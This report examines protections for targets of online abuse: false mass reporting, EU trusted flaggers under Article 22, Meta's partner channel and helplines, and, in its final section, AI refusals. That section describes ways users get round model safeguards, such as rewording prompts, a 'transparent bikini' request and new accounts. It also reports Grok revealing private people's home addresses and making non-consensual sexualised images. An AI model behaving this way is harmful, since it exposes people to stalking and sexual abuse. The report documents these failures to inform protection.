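Platforms have a financial reason to delete reported posts without looking closely. Suppose a moderator thinks a removal request is 90% likely to be false, and ignoring a genuine request carries a 1% chance of a $53,088 fine. The expected cost of leaving the post up is 10% × 1% × $53,088, or about $53. Deleting it costs the platform almost nothing, and the Act protects platforms from lawsuits over removals made in good faith. This example assumes a risk-neutral company and invented probabilities, but the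 imbalance remains unless the chance of a fine is tiny.

Something similar happened to the makers of adult games when the shop itch.io delisted every game tagged as unsafe for work, without notice, to satisfy the payment companies that Collective Shout had lobbied. It published its new policy afterwards and said that games that complied could return. Some of the delisted games had nothing to do with rape or incest, and their makers lost sales while they waited.

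Complaints about intimate pictures are comparatively easy to judge, since a moderator can usually see whether a post contains one. Complaints about harassment or threats are more dangerous because judging them depends on context. Chinese operators exploited this when they provoked the dissident Hui Bo and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. Roper's account was locked because she posted threats made against her, though a moderator who read the post in context could have recognised it as evidence.

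Under American copyright law, a user whose post is removed over a copyright complaint can send a counter-notice, and the platform must normally restore the post after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court. But the user must give a name and address, which the complainant receives. A pseudonymous activist could therefore lose either her post or her anonymity, and a false complaint might be an easy way to find out who she is.

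The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit plainly unfounded ones. This works against a persistent individual but does much less against a thousand throwaway accounts that each complain once. Platforms could treat a sudden wave of near-identical complaints as a single complaint and look at the accounts behind it, so that the number of complaints alone never gets the target suspended.

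For intimate images, a platform could hide the picture immediately, tell the person who posted it and decide afterwards. A mistake would hide a legitimate picture for a few days, while a delay could let a fake reach the victim's employer and family. Hiding political posts before reviewing them would be harmful, because they may be worthless a few days after an election or a protest. A quick appeal matters in both cases, but in 2025 none of HateAid's appeals to Instagram or TikTok succeeded. Those appeals challenged refusals to remove a post, though users who want a post restored depend on the same companies to reconsider.

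Tankard Reist's main complaint was that her group had to report every post separately. A bulk form would have saved the women many hours, but it would also have helped Hui Bo's attackers. One way to prevent that is to reserve bulk reporting for people who have proved that they are the target, or for organisations whose reports a platform has reason to trust.

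## Do trusted flaggers get results?

Caitlin Roper's group in Australia gave up on formal complaints after filing 55. In the European Union, a target can hand some of the reporting to a trusted flagger, an organisation whose reports platforms must handle before those of ordinary users. Article 22 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) created this status.

### How Article 22 works

An organisation that wants to become a trusted flagger applies to the Digital Services Coordinator in its own EU country, the national regulator that enforces the Digital Services Act. It must show that it is expert at finding and reporting some type of illegal content, independent of the platforms, and accurate and objective in its work. Once granted, the status applies throughout the EU, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The flagger must publish an annual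 report on its notices and what the platforms did about them. The coordinator can suspend or revoke the status if too many notices are inaccurate or poorly supported.

In a notice, a trusted flagger tells a platform where a post is and why the flagger considers it illegal. The platform must put the notice ahead of ordinary reports and decide without undue delay, which the Act doesn't define in hours or days. The platform may still reject the notice. Unlike trusted flaggers, national authorities can order a platform to act against illegal content (Article 9) or to hand over information about a user (Article 10).

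Flaggers get priority only for illegal content in their approved field, so an organisation approved for copyright can't use its status to report a death threat. A flood of polite accusations of bad journalism probably breaks no law, so a flagger couldn't use Article 22 against it.

### Who can turn to a flagger

By 6 November 2026, coordinators had approved 90 trusted flaggers in 22 of the 27 member states, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). Few of them have much to do with journalists, activists or survivors of partner abuse. In April, 25 of the 71 flaggers on the Commission's list covered "cyber violence" and eight covered "cyber violence against women". Another 23 covered intellectual property, almost as many as covered cyber violence.

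At least seven of the 25 are child-protection organisations. The list has no category for attacks on journalists or activists and, judging by their names, none of the 71 organisations is a press-freedom group. The eight that cover violence against women are in seven countries, with two in Germany, including HateAid.

A journalist or survivor can still ask a flagger with a broader remit for help. In Finland, for example, Someturva deals with online harassment, including intimate images shared without consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Trusted flaggers* that individuals can't become flaggers themselves.

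Many flaggers don't take requests from the public. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven flagger organisations. Three of the organisations work mainly from reports that others send them. The other four mostly look for illegal content themselves, and some answer individuals when they have time. One interviewee whose organisation takes public reports described being contacted by people who seemed to have tried everything else.

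The Commission has drafted guidelines on how regulators and platforms should apply Article 22. The European Network of Migrant Women's *Submission on the Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism under Article 22* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to violence against women, which often crosses borders and which countries don't consistently recognise as illegal. But one paragraph of the draft could help, because it would let coordinators process applications out of order. The *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) from eco, a German association of internet companies, notes that they could then bring forward applications from neglected fields. If a press-freedom organisation applied, it would be a good candidate for this.

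### How often platforms remove what flaggers report

The French association e-Enfance runs 3018, a national helpline for children and young adults who face harassment and other digital abuse. It became France's first trusted flagger in November 2024 and sent platforms 1,946 notices under Article 22 in 2025. e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* gives these results for nine services.

| Platform | Notices | Removals | Share removed |
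|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Blogger | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Roblox | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The nine services removed 67% of what e-Enfance reported to them. But more than half of these notices went to TikTok, and the other eight services removed only 48% of what they received. The report gives Blogger's rate as 70%, but 34 removals out of 63 notices is 54%.

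X answered every notice but removed less than a quarter of the material, so a platform's response rate is a poor measure of whether it helps the target. Some platforms told e-Enfance that they had taken appropriate measures without saying what these were. Others blocked the content only in France, which does little for an exiled activist whose family and supporters live in other countries.

Four-fifths of the association's removal requests concerned minors. Moderators may more readily remove a picture that humiliates a schoolgirl than an insult to a well-known journalist, so requests about adults could get worse results than these figures suggest.

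The figures also don't show how much difference trusted flagger status makes. When HateAid tested the ordinary legal reporting channel in 2025, X removed about 74% of the posts and TikTok 46%, roughly the reverse of what e-Enfance found. HateAid reported mainly hate speech and insults, while e-Enfance reported content that targeted young people, so the type of content probably matters a great deal. To isolate the effect of the status, a flagger could take a set of similar posts and report a random half with priority and the rest as an ordinary user. The annual reports don't include a test like this.

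Flaggers in other fields can do much better. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation, reported fraudulent advertising to Meta between April and December 2025. According to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*, Meta acted on 1,465 of its 1,468 reports (99.8%) and removed 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million advertisements. Debunk.org found the advertisements in Meta's public library and chose ones that broke Meta's own rules. A moderator can recognise a fake doctor selling miracle pills without knowing the people involved, but a threat in a private code between former partners is much harder to judge. One flagger interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues, whose organisation reports copyright violations and similar offences, also described a very high success rate and said that such content is "a little more black and white" than political material.

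Even easy cases can take time. Meta needed 75.4 hours on average to decide on Debunk.org's reports, with weekly averages ranging from 7.4 hours to 332.8 hours, or almost 14 days. The US deadline for removing a fake nude is 48 hours, but Article 22 sets no fixed deadline. According to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, Germany's consumer federation, also a trusted flagger, waited seven days for Facebook to act on a fraudulent seller. Its three reports to the online marketplace AliExpress in 2025 led to no deletions.

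The EU's public database, where platforms record their moderation decisions and the reasons for them, isn't a good substitute for flaggers' own reports. Sekwenz and colleagues showed their interviewees its entries on trusted flaggers. One interviewee had sent dozens of reports and thought that fewer than ten of them appeared. Another suspected that platforms record illegal posts as breaches of their own terms of service, which would hide the flagger's part in the decision. Flaggers' reports have their own bias. Debunk.org has reason to stress its successes, and e-Enfance, which wants stricter rules and more money, has reason to stress the platforms' failures.

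Flaggers don't agree on how to measure a platform's speed. At a workshop after the interviews, they debated whether to measure from when they send a report or from when the platform confirms receipt. If a flagger reports a post on Monday and the platform confirms receipt on Thursday and removes the post on Friday, the response took four days by the first measure and one day by the second.

### What a notice costs the flagger

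Sekwenz and colleagues wrote to all 46 registered flaggers in October 2025, and about 15% took part. One organisation spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time on its application. eco reports that some coordinators approve several organisations within months, while others have long backlogs and publish no timetable.

After that, each report takes a lot of work. Staff find the post, save the evidence, work out which law it breaks, fill in the platform's form, record the time and check repeatedly whether the post is still there. e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on each report on average. At that rate, its 4,150 removal requests in 2025 took roughly three full-time staff. Each successful removal took up to an hour and a half of staff time on TikTok and between four and five and a half hours on X.

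The platforms' forms add to flaggers' work. Meta lets them report 20 links at a time. Another platform accepts ten, on a page that expires after an hour. The flagger then has to request a new link to the page. If a journalist were the subject of 300 posts on each platform, her flagger would have to fill in Meta's form 15 times and the other platform's 30 times. One platform required a personal phone number to open an account, and an organisation doesn't have one.

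Interviewees also described takedowns that didn't last. One organisation reported some large pages that came down three times, and each time their owners got them back. The same organisation also helps owners of credible accounts recover them after a wrongful suspension. This could help victims of mass reporting, who usually struggle to reach anyone at the platform.

None of the seven organisations got extra money for flagging. People did it alongside their other duties or, in one organisation, whenever someone had time. One interviewee also felt exposed, because they expected a platform that ended up in court to try to discredit the flagger's evidence.

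e-Enfance wants the largest platforms to pay for flaggers' work through a European fund, modelled on the annual fee they already pay the Commission for supervising them. A central fund would keep flaggers from depending on any one company, which matters because the law requires them to be independent. One of the proposed criteria for dividing the money is the number of reports an organisation submits. e-Enfance would also take their quality into account, but paying by volume could still encourage flaggers to prefer easy cases to a difficult one that takes a whole afternoon.

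Trusted flagger status doesn't help with some of the worst material. More than half of e-Enfance's removal requests, 2,199 of the 4,150, concerned private messaging services, which Article 22 doesn't cover. This gap is particularly serious for survivors of partner abuse, because an abuser can do most of his damage in private messages. Some platforms also refused to act against an account used to contact a victim because the abuse had continued on another service. e-Enfance found no working way to report anything to Doxbin, a site where people publish others' private details, or to three other sites, and the DSA doesn't help much when a site's operator ignores it.

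### Meta's Trusted Partner programme

Large platforms gave some organisations a faster way to report content years before the DSA. A study for the Commission, published in May 2026, counted 47 voluntary schemes, of which platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and governments four (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Cyber violence, including violence against women, was among the subjects they covered most often. The study was meant to map the organisations involved and the early implementation of Article 22 (European Commission, 2026, *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism*), and its count of schemes can't show whether they get harmful posts removed.

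There is more evidence about Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which had 465 member organisations in 122 countries in February 2023. It is open to groups outside the EU, so it can reach activists in places like Uganda or Sudan, whose local organisations can't become trusted flaggers. Besides illegal posts, partners can report hacked accounts, impersonation of journalists and posts that Meta removed by mistake. They can also ask Meta to deactivate a detained person's account so that the police can't use it to write to the person's contacts.

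Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and is itself a partner, reviewed Meta's partner programme in *Safety at Stake* (2023). It interviewed, surveyed or spoke informally with 24 partners from every major region. Almost all of those interviewed had waited more than a month for an answer at least once, and more than a third had waited several months. Almost all had sent at least one report that got only an automatic confirmation. Meta took 232 days to answer one of Internews' own reports, about incitement to violence against LGBT people, and then left the posts up.

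One partner said that Meta usually answered within two weeks if the case involved a human rights defender or activist. Meta took much longer on cases of gender-based violence and often didn't answer. After Russia's 2022 invasion, partners in Ukraine heard back within one to three days, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Some partners skipped the official channel and used WhatsApp or Signal to contact Meta employees they knew, which worked much better. Two partners had stopped sending reports.

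By contrast, Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) reports a median time to a final answer of 1.02 days in the second quarter of 2022, which falls within the period Internews reviewed, and 0.87 days two years later. Over the same two years, the share of cases Meta resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81%. Partners reported 11,800 pieces of content in the 2022 quarter and 49,200 in the 2024 quarter.

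Both accounts could be accurate, because a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. Suppose that partners send 100 reports, 80 from a country where Meta answers in one day and 20 from countries where it takes two months. The median is one day and Meta resolves 80% of cases within five days, but every partner in the other countries waits two months. These figures are invented, but the contrast resembles the one Internews described between Ukraine and Ethiopia.

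Meta also measures its response time only from when it receives a report. Partners had to write from approved email addresses, and Internews found that someone who used another address got no error message. If a new employee's reports were lost this way, Meta's figures probably don't include them.

Internews relied on partners it already knew because Meta declined to tell the others about the review. The 24 partners in the review were about 5% of the total, and dissatisfied partners may have been more willing to talk. The review therefore shows that very long delays happened in several parts of the world, but not how common they were. Meta's figures cover all reports and can show the typical speed, but they aren't broken down by country or type of abuse. They also don't include how many of the reported posts Meta removed, and a quick refusal counts as a resolved case.

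The published figures end in mid-2024, before Meta loosened some of its rules. Partners who now report threats or hate speech may get an equally quick answer but a different decision. Meta can also change or close a voluntary programme at any time, whereas Article 22 is legally binding on platforms.

### Helplines for individuals

A reporter or survivor can't use any of these channels in her own name, so she needs an organisation that takes on individual cases. Access Now, an international digital rights group, runs a Digital Security Helpline for activists, journalists and other members of civil society. Internews lists it among the outside channels through which urgent cases reach Meta. Internews did not review these outside channels but said that they deserve scrutiny too.

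e-Enfance's figures give an idea of what a helpline does. In 2025 its 3018 line received 124,500 requests and handled 44,028 cases. It asked for the removal of content or an account 4,150 times, fewer than one request for every ten cases. A quarter of the cases needed more than one contact. The helpline's staff includes psychologists, lawyers, social workers and former police officers, who spend most of their time on things other than takedowns. Callers can reach it every day of the week, and Instagram has put a button for calling it into its harassment reporting form. It is meant for people up to their mid-twenties, so most journalists and most survivors of partner abuse are too old for it.

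Specialised helplines support adults whose intimate pictures someone has shared. SWGfL, which runs StopNCII, and other organisations that run victim helplines have published principles for flagger programmes. One is that a platform should give flaggers a working contact, with a way to keep it up to date. Internews' experience with unapproved email addresses shows why this matters.

A platform can legally refuse a helpline's request, but it can't so easily ignore an order from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. However, eSafety must first judge a post serious enough, and Roper says most of the posts her group reported didn't meet that standard. A helpline without legal power can still report borderline posts to the platform, whose own rules may be stricter than the law.

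EU law requires trusted flaggers to publish their results, so a newsroom can compare flaggers before an attack. Helplines without that status have no such duty under Article 22. Before relying on one, a journalist could ask how many cases like hers it handled in the past year, how many posts were removed and how long removal took.

### The risk to lawful speech

Any fast-track system for removing posts can also remove legal ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 raised this problem in their response to the draft guidelines, *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026). They don't want to abolish trusted flaggers, and they stress that non-governmental organisations have an important role in reporting abuse. But they warn that platforms may check a notice less thoroughly because it comes from a trusted flagger.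 They also object to a passage in the draft suggesting that if a notice reports a post as illegal in one country, it could help platforms identify the post as illegal in others. Insulting a politician may be a crime in one member state but legal in another.

The Commission replies that the platform alone decides whether content is illegal. EFF and ARTICLE 19 welcome the draft's statement that a flagger's priority doesn't release platforms from their duty to decide carefully and fairly. The draft also recommends an extra verification step for flaggers' notices. eco opposes this step because the DSA doesn't require it and it would create a lot of work for platforms. If the step is dropped, as the companies want, the free-expression argument becomes stronger.

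The results so far suggest that platforms don't automatically act on flaggers' reports of abuse. X left up 50 of the 65 items that e-Enfance reported, and one flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that a platform had repeatedly declined its reports. But a platform that rejects most notices may be doing so carelessly. Debunk.org's 99.8% could likewise reflect either excellent reports or a lack of checking by Meta. Independent lawyers could settle this by reviewing a random sample of the posts that platforms removed after a flagger's notice.

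Organisations that help people under attack can easily become targets themselves. In Germany, opponents of the system call trusted flaggers an "opinion police". heise online reports that REspect!, the first organisation to get trusted flagger status there, faced hatred, ridicule and defamation, and that the United States imposed sanctions on two HateAid activists. A small organisation may decide that the status isn't worth the trouble. EFF and ARTICLE 19 ask for measures to shield flaggers from abusive campaigns.

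### When the flagger belongs to the state

Activists in conflict with a government have a more specific reason to worry. On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts on social media, report illegal ones to platforms and apply for trusted flagger status. The Commission says this is necessary because smuggling networks use social media to organise illegal border crossings. No law enforcement body has had the status so far, though a few public bodies do, including financial supervisors that report scams and the Flemish human rights institute in Belgium.

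Under the European Commission's plan to make Frontex a trusted flagger, the agency could also ask national authorities to order a post's removal or demand information about its author. EFF and 27 other organisations called on the Commission to withdraw the plan (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status*). They expect platforms to treat a notice from Frontex as an order, because the agency could also request a real one.

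An activist might film border guards beating migrants and post the videos. The proposed monitoring covers posts about violence at borders, disruption of border infrastructure and disinformation, so it could include her videos. If Frontex reported one as illegal, the platform would have to handle its notice before others, and a nervous moderator might remove the video without much thought. Frontex could also ask a national authority to find out who runs the account, which is a greater danger than losing a post if she works under a pseudonym. The proposal would let Frontex cooperate with authorities outside the EU on how to respond to posts, and those could include the government she fled.

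The Chinese operators who forged American court documents to use against a dissident's account understood how useful an official-looking request can be. An agency with trusted flagger status could make such a request without forging documents.

The Commission says its proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order, since Frontex would only ask for orders and the platform would still assess each notice. This defence is awkward because paragraph 31 of the Commission's own draft guidelines recommends that national authorities with the power to issue removal orders shouldn't also be trusted flaggers. As an example of good practice, the draft describes a regulator that turns down such an authority because platforms couldn't tell whether it was writing as a trusted flagger or issuing an order.

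Frontex may still qualify because of a gap in the wording, since it is an EU agency and would request orders, not issue them. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, from an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, describes a similar gap, in which a police unit with no power to order a removal may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. EFF and ARTICLE 19 want regulators to refuse the status to law enforcement in general, which would be a clearer rule. Even eco, which disagrees with them about much else, is concerned about giving the status to public authorities.

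The guidelines weren't final when the dispute began. The Commission consulted on the draft until 10 July and planned to adopt a final version in the second half of 2026. On 18 November, Jahangir still described the guidance as under development. The European Board for Digital Services' (2026) summary of the national regulators' meeting the next day mentions new guidelines on elections but none on trusted flaggers. Nothing indicates that the Commission had adopted the trusted flagger guidelines by early December. They won't be binding even once adopted, so a coordinator could still approve Frontex.

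For now, an activist can avoid state bodies by choosing a non-governmental flagger. She should still check who funds it, because she may have to give it her account names, her evidence and sometimes her real identity. All seven organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues studied disclosed their funding on their websites, and some of the money came from governments.

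## Do refusals by AI models protect the people who would be targeted?

A refusal by an AI model can stop abuse before it exists, unlike blocking, reporting or flagging. When it works, the target has no abuse to document and may never learn that anyone tried. It also protects people who have no newsroom, lawyer or helpline to support them. But it depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful, and on the attacker having no easy substitute for the model.

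### How companies limit their models

Companies that host AI models usually combine several safeguards, the most basic of which is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers give it many examples of such requests paired with refusals and reward it for refusing new ones. The model picks up a general habit, so it can refuse a request it has never seen, but it can also miss one with unfamiliar wording.

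Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Checking the answer is especially useful for pictures, because a mild request can produce a harmful image. For example, Grok users got round its limits by asking for a "transparent bikini", according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. A filter that checked the finished picture could have caught this.

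Some image generators also restrict images of real people. A service can refuse to depict anyone it recognises, which helps politicians and film stars more than a local reporter it doesn't recognise. A rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph protects all of them equally. Neither rule can establish whether the person pictured consented, since the model can't contact them.

A company can also watch how an account behaves, limit its requests, require payment or ban the user. Bans are easy to evade. OpenAI banned the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, but she opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

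| Safeguard | What it examines | How an attacker gets past it | What happens on a downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The request and the conversation so far | Rewords the request or splits it up | It works at first, but users can train it away |
| Filters | The request and the finished answer | Finds something the filter misses | The user can leave them out |
| Limits on likenesses | Names, faces and uploaded photographs | Picks someone the software doesn't recognise | Only limits built in by training remain |
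| Account bans | Behaviour over time | Opens another account | There is no account to ban |

### What a single request reveals

Much AI-assisted harassment relies on requests that look ordinary. Suppose a man wants to drive a local reporter off social media. He asks a chatbot to summarise her last 200 posts, list the places she mentions, write 30 comments from disappointed readers and vary the style so that each seems to come from a different person. A journalism student might make the first two requests, and an advertising agency might make requests like the last two. The comments that attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* were similarly unremarkable.

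The signs of a campaign are a large number of requests and a name that recurs in them. A company can look for these in one account's history, but if an attacker spreads the work over three services, each company sees only part of it. ChatGPT refused to help a Chinese operator with a plan against Sanae Takaichi, and he gave himself away by returning to the same service with a status report.

Some models also fail when the user makes his intentions fairly plain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as people interested in violence. Their scenarios included political assassinations, and their messages contained clues such as racist remarks. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, Security Management reports. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI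 97% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. The test covered violent attacks, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse to help with harassment. But it shows that a target's safety can depend heavily on which chatbot her attacker uses.

Developers often publish refusal rates in system cards (also called model cards), which describe a model and its safety tests. These rates are useful to potential targets only if the card reports harassment and surveillance separately from subjects such as weapons. Even then, a high refusal rate for single requests can overstate the protection, because a user can keep trying. If a model refuses 95% of harassing requests and a user tries ten different wordings, each with the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At a refusal rate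 of 99%, it is still about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that recognises one wording will probably recognise a similar one, but the user also learns from each refusal. Tests of whole conversations, in which the tester keeps trying, would better measure what a persistent harasser can get.

### Asking for a home address

Requests for someone's address are easier to judge than requests for comments, and chatbots have differed sharply in how they handle requests for addresses. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* describes a test that the technology site Futurism ran in late 2025. The reporters gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, sometimes adding only the word "address". Ten answers contained the person's current home address, seven an old one and four a work address. In about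 a dozen cases Grok listed other people with similar names, and it flatly refused once.

Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that nobody had requested. Its mistakes were dangerous too, because an old address can lead a stalker to whoever lives there now. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparably simple requests, though Harrison Dupré gives no count for them.

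Grok's model card at the time mentioned filters that reject certain classes of harmful requests, but it didn't specifically list stalking, harassment or requests for personal information. xAI's terms of service did prohibit violating a person's privacy. The company can close an account for breaking that rule, but by then the user already has the person's address.

A refusal may also withhold very little information. For *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, Sherman (2026) asked four other chatbots whether they could provide someone's home address. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look. Gemini named several people-search sites and types of public record. ChatGPT gave general categories and warnings, then named ten data brokers when he asked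 for them.

Sherman never named a person, so his check doesn't show how the four chatbots would have treated a real target. It does show how little a refused user has to do next. Sherman could also have found the brokers with a search engine, and they sell many records for a few dollars or less. The chatbots that refused left the user the tedious work of searching several databases and working out which person with a given name is the right one. That may be enough to stop someone acting in anger. A stricter model could also refuse the second question, but a survivor who wants her own address taken down needs the same list of brokers.

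Sherman notes that Futurism's screenshots show data brokers cited as sources for at least some of the addresses. Removing a broker's record can therefore also keep an address out of the answers of a chatbot that doesn't refuse such requests.

### Unequal refusals

AI models are more likely to refuse hateful requests about some groups than others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the difference by changing only the target of a request. They inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 templates that asked for something hateful, such as an essay on why a group shouldn't hold important jobs, to make 32,800 requests. Another 9,600 requests combined two characteristics, such as nationality and gender. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024.

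The models generally refused most often when the request attacked transgender people and least often when it attacked men or women, though the differences were not statistically significant for GPT-4o. Among religions, all three models refused most often when the request attacked Jews and Muslims and least often when it attacked Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, and Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least protected.

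Llama, the only open-weight model of the three, complied about twice as often as the others. Turning on Gemini's adjustable filter, set to block only text it rates as very probably harmful, did not significantly change the results.

Llama's refusals were also easy to bypass. Khorramrouz and Levy gave Llama hateful text it had written about one group and asked it to rewrite the text to be about a group it had refused to attack. Two people judged 500 of these attempts. One counted 94% as successful and the other 85%.

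The experiment has several weaknesses. Most of the original requests came from software, all were in English, and the researchers ran the test only once. Their automatic method recognised full refusals very accurately but often confused compliance with a partial refusal, so the refusal rates are more reliable than the compliance rates. The companies have also released several generations of models since then.

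Most victims of AI-generated fake nudes are women, and women were among the groups these models protected least. But the study tested insults to groups, so it doesn't show that a model would readily help to harass a particular woman. A harasser usually names a person or uploads her photograph, and may not mention her gender or religion. Someone could adapt the method to individuals by sending identical requests about a famous actress, a local reporter and an invented person.

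### Grok on X

The clearest evidence on whether safeguards reduce abuse comes from X in the winter of 2025–26. It is close to a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control change one condition while others stay much the same. In late December, any user could ask Grok in a public reply to alter someone else's photograph. Around 9 January, X announced that it had limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such pictures with Grok on X in countries where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

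CCDH produced the best-known estimate of the scale. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* reports that the researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, then used an OpenAI model to score each one for sexualised content. The model flagged 12,995, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling the sample up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. Politicians such as Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, appeared in the images.

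With a sample this large, chance would typically shift the estimate by no more than about 30,000 images either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. The New York Times' (2026) deliberately cautious count, which included only images of women, found 1.8 million, or 41% of the posts it reviewed. CCDH didn't examine the prompts, the original photographs or whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or of invented people. The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of victims remains unknown.

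*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) is a report by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that investigates algorithms. About half of the images in its first sample, from 25 December to 1 January, showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. By 13 and 14 January, the share of such images had fallen below 10%.

The timing makes it hard to tell which safeguard caused the fall. X announced its main restriction on 14 January, after most of the fall had happened. The limit to paying users may have contributed, although The Star reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images afterwards. X may also have made other changes before announcing them. Users may have lost interest or become nervous when governments began to investigate. But AI Forensics measured the share of images that were revealing, so if the paywall also reduced the total, the number of revealing images fell by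 a larger proportion than the share did.

On Grok's own website and app, which xAI also ran, AI Forensics found that Grok still made far more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it examined 2,000 user conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. That figure doesn't show how many of the people were real. When Euronews tried a sexual prompt a day later, Grok declined and replied that users couldn't reliably make such images any more. This is weak evidence, because it was only one prompt and a chatbot's description of its own limits is unreliable.

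Even so, the change on X probably helped some women. Grok had been posting the altered pictures publicly, in replies that the women's followers could see. Someone who uses the website has to save the picture and post it himself, from an account that X can suspend. The restriction did not protect a woman whose former partner makes the picture on the website and sends it to her employer.

The safeguards also didn't hold completely. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had still found explicit material on the platform. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok would still produce sexualised pictures when the user stated that the person hadn't consented. The article doesn't make clear who ran those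 tests or when. If the finding is right, Grok was failing in the easiest case, because the user had told it about the lack of consent, which a model can't normally know.

### Regulators and Grok

In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). Ofcom could therefore examine Grok on X, where the safeguards had improved, but not xAI, the separate company that ran Grok's website and app. Later that month it announced an audit of X and Grok, in which researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

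On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom explains that if it thinks X has, it must publish a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. Parliament has meanwhile dealt with the gap in jurisdiction. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act requires AI chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes.

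The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act in January, and it was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that X should have dealt with the problem long before. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had published three of these assessments, and none mentioned Grok. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. She questions whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools or only needed to enforce existing law.

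For the women in the pictures, the speed of the response matters as much as the outcome. X changed Grok within about three weeks, under pressure from the press, several governments and threatened lawsuits. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot by then. Formal decisions in Britain and the EU were still pending months later, so they did not help stop the first wave, though they may deter the next company.

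### Where refused users go

The main objection to refusals is that people can switch to tools that don't refuse. Such tools are easy to find on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open AI models. It also hosts "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing tools there the same plain request to undress a woman, and seven complied. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests.

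AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found signs of moderation in only 3% of the Hugging Face Spaces it audited, although Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual images made without consent. The researchers also built a decoy Space that produced no pictures but recorded what visitors requested. It received more than 1,000 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. That makes at least 600 attempts on a page that nobody had advertised for the purpose. In 95% of cases the target was a woman.

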